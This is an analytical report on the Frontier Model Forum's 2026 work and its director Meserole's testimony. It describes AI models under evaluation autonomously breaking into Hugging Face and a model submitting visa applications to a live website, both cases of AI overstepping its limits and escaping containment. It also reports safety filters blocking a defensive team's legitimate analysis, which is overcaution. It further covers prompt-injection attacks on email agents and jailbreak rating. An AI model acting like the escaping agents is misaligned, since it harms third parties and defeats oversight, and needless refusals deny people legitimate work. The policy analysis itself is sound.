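| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5, an advanced Anthropic model, out of service. It did so because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic had restored the model worldwide by 3 July. The Forum has not claimed any part in handling the case.

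Through information sharing, other developers would have received the jailbreak itself and could have tried it on their own models. An incident report to an authority would have described what had happened, when, and how serious it was, but not necessarily the technique. The report might not have been compulsory, since a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm could fail to meet the legal definition of an incident. Anthropic's own staff had to respond to the jailbreak by reproducing it, judging what it enabled, and deciding whether the safeguards needed to change.

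The Forum's advice on designing these systems is sensible but convenient for its members. It wants precise definitions of a reportable incident, written with input from the companies that will have to report, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It also wants assurance that sharing information voluntarily won't trigger a duty to report it. This is reasonable for near misses, because companies that expect a penalty will keep quiet about them. For serious incidents, the duty to report should depend on what happened, whether or not the company has already told its competitors. The Forum does not argue otherwise, but legislators would need to keep any such exemption narrow.

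### Thresholds for cyberattacks

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the Forum's first technical report on a single area of risk. It found that members' cyber thresholds were mostly variations on two scenarios. In one, a model significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. In the other, an AI system carries out an entire attack without human help.

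As with biology, companies word their thresholds differently. In January 2026 Amazon's threshold concerned a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. One of Meta's described the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice. Google DeepMind's referred to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale", without specifying who would receive the help. Nearly every company treated the discovery of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, as a major warning sign.

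Most thresholds barely cover expert attackers such as state hacking groups. Microsoft's "critical" level is an exception, since it includes help that lets a well-resourced expert develop new attacks on hardened targets. The Forum acknowledged that expert attackers may be able to do the most harm, but suggested that they gain less from AI in the short term and may pay more attention to international norms. However, a small improvement to an already dangerous group could matter more than a large improvement to a beginner, and some states have shown little respect for norms in cyberspace.

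The danger is also hard to judge because a model that finds a software flaw can help an attacker exploit it or the software's owner repair it. Companies therefore have to consider who benefits more.

The available tests can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent solves security puzzles in an isolated environment, but it may have seen published solutions during training. A cyber range is more realistic because it simulates a whole network, though usually without anyone defending it. In both, the result depends on how well the evaluators equip the agent with tools. The Forum therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence. It suggests checking whether a model does significantly better than existing resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining deeper access to a network and attacking a hardened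 target without human help. It does not specify how much of this evidence is enough.

Anthropic, a Forum member, faced the same problem when it designed the safeguards for Fable 5. It tried to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, while still allowing routine defensive work. It also deliberately blocked many harmless requests that looked slightly risky, because a stricter filter lets fewer dangerous ones through. This means security professionals lose some legitimate uses of the model.

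### Four layers of agent security

Those thresholds concern people who use AI to attack others. In June 2026 the Forum turned to attacks on AI agents that people use for ordinary work. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an agent reads hostile instructions and treats them as legitimate. The Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email with hidden text that directs the recipient's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

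The Forum describes four layers at which someone can defend an agent:

- The model. Developers can train it to treat security as a priority and to rank its operator's instructions above text from strangers.
- The surrounding system. Fixed limits determine which files and networks the agent can reach, and classifiers look for signs of an attack.
- The harness, which is the software that manages the agent's prompts, memory and sequence of steps. Since every action passes through it, it is a good place for monitoring and logs.
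- The tools. Some developers offer a directory of vetted tools and let users test others in isolation before giving them real data.

The model and the classifiers are probabilistic, so they will sometimes miss an attack. Fixed limits are dependable if set up properly. For example, an agent that cannot send email will not forward the inbox, however the attacker words the instructions. The Forum therefore recommends against relying on detection alone.

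One way to choose the limits is to avoid what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The email agent in the example has all three. Removing any one of them, for instance by letting the agent write only to approved recipients, blocks the attack. But it also makes the agent less useful, and the Forum leaves deployers to weigh that tradeoff.

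Another common safeguard is to ask a person to approve important actions. The Forum warned that users may approve these requests without reading them, which creates only an illusion of oversight, and that checking every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel. The brief divides responsibility for security among developers, deployers, tool providers and users. This is realistic because each controls different layers, but it doesn't settle who is liable when an attack gets past all of them.

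### Rating jailbreaks

Developers can't fix every jailbreak at once. AI Frontiers described research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. In November 2026 the Forum released a system for deciding which jailbreaks matter most. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

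The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four categories for rating a jailbreak. Capability gain and capability scope describe what the jailbreak unlocks, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how readily an attacker could use it. An assessor scores the jailbreak in each category, and the combined scores determine its tier.

Suppose one jailbreak gives attackers expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but took a specialist months to find, remains confidential and needs skill to use. A second is widely available online and anyone can copy it, but it provides only what free security tools already do. The first would score high for gain and scope and low for both kinds of ease, and the second would score the opposite. If the framework simply added up the scores, their totals might be close, although the second jailbreak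 gives attackers almost nothing new.

A draft scale that Anthropic published when it restored Fable 5 has a rule for this. Its four categories are nearly the same as the Forum's, and their scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0. The second jailbreak would therefore not count as a risk, however widely it had spread. Assessors can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

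Anthropic's draft measures a jailbreak's gain against the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have rated as severe in December 2021, before other tools could find it. Today it would rate as zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach makes sense for deciding what to fix now, but it brings back the problem that the Forum called "risk creep" in its work on thresholds, since each new model raises the baseline for judging the next jailbreak.

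The Forum's framework very probably grew out of Anthropic's draft. The categories match closely, and Anthropic was already working on its version with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. It is less clear how much Anthropic's discussions with the White House in June influenced either version. Anthropic acknowledged feedback from the government and wanted a scale that would let companies and officials discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, so the dispute over Fable 5 probably had some influence. The Forum did not mention those discussions when it released the framework, and there is no public evidence that they led directly to it.

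Executives from five members endorsed the framework in the Forum's announcement, which had no statement from Meta. The Forum did not announce any deadlines for fixing the most serious jailbreaks, so companies can use the ratings to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but not how quickly to fix them. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether those ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is accepting public comments on the first version until 21 December 2026.

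## Meserole's public case on frontier risk, 2023 to 2026

Meserole has published little in his own name since he joined the Forum. Apart from short comments in announcements, his public record as executive director consists mainly of two brief letters, some talks and interviews, and ten pages of written testimony to Congress in June 2026, the only place where he argues a case at any length.

### Letters and talks, 2023 to 2025

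Meserole's statement on his appointment, in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, named no particular risk. In December 2023, he wrote in his first end-of-year letter, the Forum's *Year in Review*, that the new capabilities of frontier systems had "raised concerns about risks". He did not specify the risks, but wrote that it was important to act now. Most of the letter set out plans for 2024, including an advisory board whose members the Forum would soon announce. Both Meserole and the founders had therefore promised outside advisers, a promise the Forum later dropped.

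In March 2025 Meserole spoke to the Naples Council on World Affairs in Florida and gave an interview to WGCU, the local public radio station. The introduction to *The challenges of ensuring 'Frontier' AI models are safe* (WGCU, 2025) described the Forum's subject as risks to public safety and even national security. In his *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* that December, he reported progress on best practices, research funding and information sharing. He referred to "the most severe risks from the most advanced AI models" but again didn't list them, and he no longer mentioned an advisory board.

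Meserole's recommendations hardly changed over these years, but the vocabulary shifted from safety towards security. He wanted better evaluations, common practices and more exchange between companies. WGCU called him an expert on AI safety, international governance and global cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists, which gave him an award for his work in industry, describes him the same way in its profile, *Executive Director, Frontier Model Forum*. The Frontier Model Forum now calls him an expert on "frontier AI security" in its own profile. Governments made a similar change in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its equivalent, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models.

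### Whether the new cyber capabilities were on trend

On 4 June 2026, Meserole testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) argued that the newest models' cyber capabilities followed a long-standing trend and posed credible risks, and that existing tools could do a great deal to manage those risks.

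For the first claim, Meserole relied on a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. In this benchmark, an AI agent has to fix real faults in existing software. He called the forecast "largely on point", since the leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026 and Mythos then scored 93%.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the forecast in two steps in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and their Elo ratings, which reflect how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's rating to its benchmark score. Together, these fits imply that the odds of a leading model solving a task grow by a constant factor each year. The 87% figure is for agents with the best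 available tools and prompts, and the forecast for agents with a simple set-up was 54%.

Meserole quoted the figure correctly, and the scores are close to the line. The models of early 2026 scored about seven points below it, and Mythos scored about two points above. When Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on older models and benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 points, so neither gap is unusual.

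But Meserole also said there had been no sudden jump, which is a claim about pace. A rise from 80% to 93% increases the odds of success from 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. At the forecast's rate, that would have taken nine or ten months, but it took about three. Leading models had fallen below the trend, and Mythos moved above it in one step.

A larger problem is that SWE-bench Verified measures software engineering. Finding and fixing flaws is relevant to hacking, but an attacker also has to exploit them, move through a network and avoid detection. Meserole didn't mention the same paper's separate forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, though he did tell the subcommittee that Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task.

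| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Same trend in April 2026 (interpolated) | Forecast date for 90%, with 95% interval | Mythos, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | about 91% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | 93% |
| Cybench | 66% | about 75% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | 100% |

Progress on Cybench, the cyber benchmark, was well ahead of the forecast. Mythos reached 100% eight months before the forecasters' best guess for when a model would reach 90%, at the very start of the range they considered plausible. They had warned that their forecast might be too conservative, because it did not allow for models that spend more computing power on reasoning and because few people had yet tried hard to get good Cybench scores. Meserole had cited the paper as evidence of a steady trend, but cyber skills on this benchmark improved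 faster than that trend.

His other evidence is more relevant because it concerns real software. In 2024 an AI agent in a US government competition found and patched one flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In spring 2025, UC Berkeley researchers found 15 zero-days using the leading models of the time. That summer Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20. These results show that AI was finding serious flaws well before Mythos, and anyone following the field should have expected it to find more. They can't show how fast AI was improving, because the three teams used different tools on different software, and Meserole gave no comparable count for 2026.

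His conclusion that the new capabilities "should not have come as a surprise" is therefore right about their direction but not their speed. If progress is steady, officials can plan around published forecasts, but if models can gain cyber skills eight months early, officials need safeguards in place before the forecast dates.

### Attackers, weak targets and copied models

The second claim is stronger. Meserole said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. One group had written malware that, while running, used a general-purpose model to generate malicious functions. Criminals with little skill were using AI to write ransomware and then selling it. His evidence came mainly from threat reports by Google and Anthropic, both Forum members, but developers are the ones who can see what users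 do with their models.

He was most worried about small organisations in water, energy, healthcare and local government. Skilled attackers may not have thought them worth the effort in the past, but automation reduces the effort each attempt takes. This argument doesn't depend on whether progress was on trend. He acknowledged in a footnote that it was still unclear which attackers would benefit most.

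Meserole then argued that adversarial distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs, made all of these threats worse. He was blunter about this than the Forum had been in its February brief. He warned that foreign rivals could use copied capabilities against the United States. He said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had been accused of such copying and that attackers had used its model.

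Meserole went too far in saying that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without a parallel effort against distillation. A water utility that patches its software is safer whichever model an attacker uses, and most of his recommendations would help even if distillation continued. Safeguards on American models do achieve less, though, when attackers can download a similar model without them.

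### His recommendations

Meserole grouped his proposals under four headings:

- **Defence.** Defenders should get advanced cyber capabilities before attackers do, and use them to find and patch flaws, sort through security alerts and rewrite old software in safer programming languages. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber already offered vetted specialists this kind of access.
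- **Information sharing.** Policymakers should strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's own agreement and developers' arrangements with CAISI. They should also clarify what antitrust and export-control law allows companies to share, and when the government might have to publish what companies tell it voluntarily.
- **Security practice.** Organisations should apply established controls such as access limits and continuous monitoring, restrict each AI agent to what its task requires, and support work on standards.
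- **Measurement.** Researchers should build harder cyber tests based on realistic attacks, because many models now score too highly on the existing ones for the results to be informative.

Meserole said he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", in line with the Forum's policy against lobbying, and he did not endorse or oppose any bill. But he did take policy positions when he advised policymakers to build on existing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels" and asked for legal guidance that would make sharing easier for the Forum's members.

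The advice is also hard to reconcile with his account of the problem. Meserole said he had joined the Forum because he believed the world would need trusted channels from industry to the public and policymakers. He also said policymakers' awareness of the trend had been "relatively low". If they missed a trend that had been visible for nearly two years, the existing channels weren't working well. But some were very new. The government's latest agreements to review models before release, with companies including Google and Microsoft, were only a month old.

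### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, five weeks after the hearing, an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face, the main online repository of AI models and datasets. Ten days later OpenAI announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack during an evaluation of their offensive cyber capabilities. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien called it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved third party's systems on their own from start to finish. According to The Record, the agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

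No attacker had ordered the break-in, but Meserole's testimony had dealt almost entirely with people who misuse AI. That emphasis was natural because the subcommittee had asked about cybersecurity, and the Forum's papers on safety frameworks did cover models that pursue aims nobody gave them. Meserole did recommend fixed limits on what an agent can reach, to contain the damage when something goes wrong, and OpenAI's test environment evidently lacked limits that held. He also urged researchers to make cyber evaluations more realistic, with tasks such as exploiting flaws and keeping access to a network, but did not discuss how to contain the agents during those tests. The OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation of these same skills.

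The aftermath also complicates his advice on defence. Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own machines. Any trusted-access programmes that existed at the time did not give the team a usable frontier model when it needed one. Open-weight models can evidently help defenders as well as the attackers Meserole described.

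Policy Gradients' *Control Failure* argued that policymakers must plan for models that decide on their own to do harm. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model will miss such cases, because the dangerous model may still be in internal testing. Reporting laws have a similar gap. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports in August, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

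Neither Meserole nor the Forum appears to have commented publicly on the break-in by early December 2026. The Forum's November system for rating jailbreaks again concerns people who misuse a model. Members may have discussed the incident through their confidential channel, and Meserole is badly placed to criticise OpenAI in public because his board includes an OpenAI representative. Still, he had said that the public and policymakers needed trusted channels for learning about events of this kind.

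### The planned Standards Authority

By September 2026 three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning another organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The idea grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the companies had begun talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for joint work on testing and auditing.

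李 described the plan in more detail in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and define what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more, though they had not settled how to divide the work. The Authority would write the criteria for which models need assessment, and the group did not expect these to cover Meta or many open-weight developers at first.

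The Authority would set standards for individual models and approve the people who check them, whereas the Forum describes good practice, leaves each member to decide what to do about it, and doesn't judge whether a particular model is safe enough. Meserole had told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than "standing up new institutions from scratch". He was talking about information channels, but three of the Forum's members evidently thought that testing and auditing needed a new institution.

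The working group considered several people to lead or advise the Authority, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though it had not yet approached all of them. Meserole was not among the reported names. The Forum's website still lists him as executive director, and there is no sign of a successor.

### Arguments over self-regulation

The companies based their plan on FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal regulator supervises FINRA. As of late September, the companies had not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

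Supporters can point to expertise and speed. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract top technical staff and pay for computing power. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves, and in October it joined leading developers in a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a positive step in many ways but warned that other questions remained open.

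Critics objected to the companies' power over rivals and their lack of accountability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that a new body would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one to be seen responding to a risk.

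Gomez's objection is serious if the Authority's standards become a condition of doing business, because small developers would then have to meet rules that their largest competitors wrote. If the standards remain optional, the more likely problem is that a company ignores an inconvenient result. Open membership and outside directors would help protect small developers, but only a law or a powerful customer can stop a company from ignoring results. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, including legal access to models, independent verification of safety claims and the power to stop a dangerous system. An industry body could help with verification, but it could not give a government the other two powers.

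The companies had apparently not launched the Authority by early December. Meanwhile, they continued to sign voluntary pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to ten principles for responsible development.

The US government had also begun to take on parts of the Authority's intended job. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier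 AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute named the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This is probably CAISI under a new name.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that three serious proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Unless the Authority opens within weeks, developers will have to choose those auditors before it can certify any.
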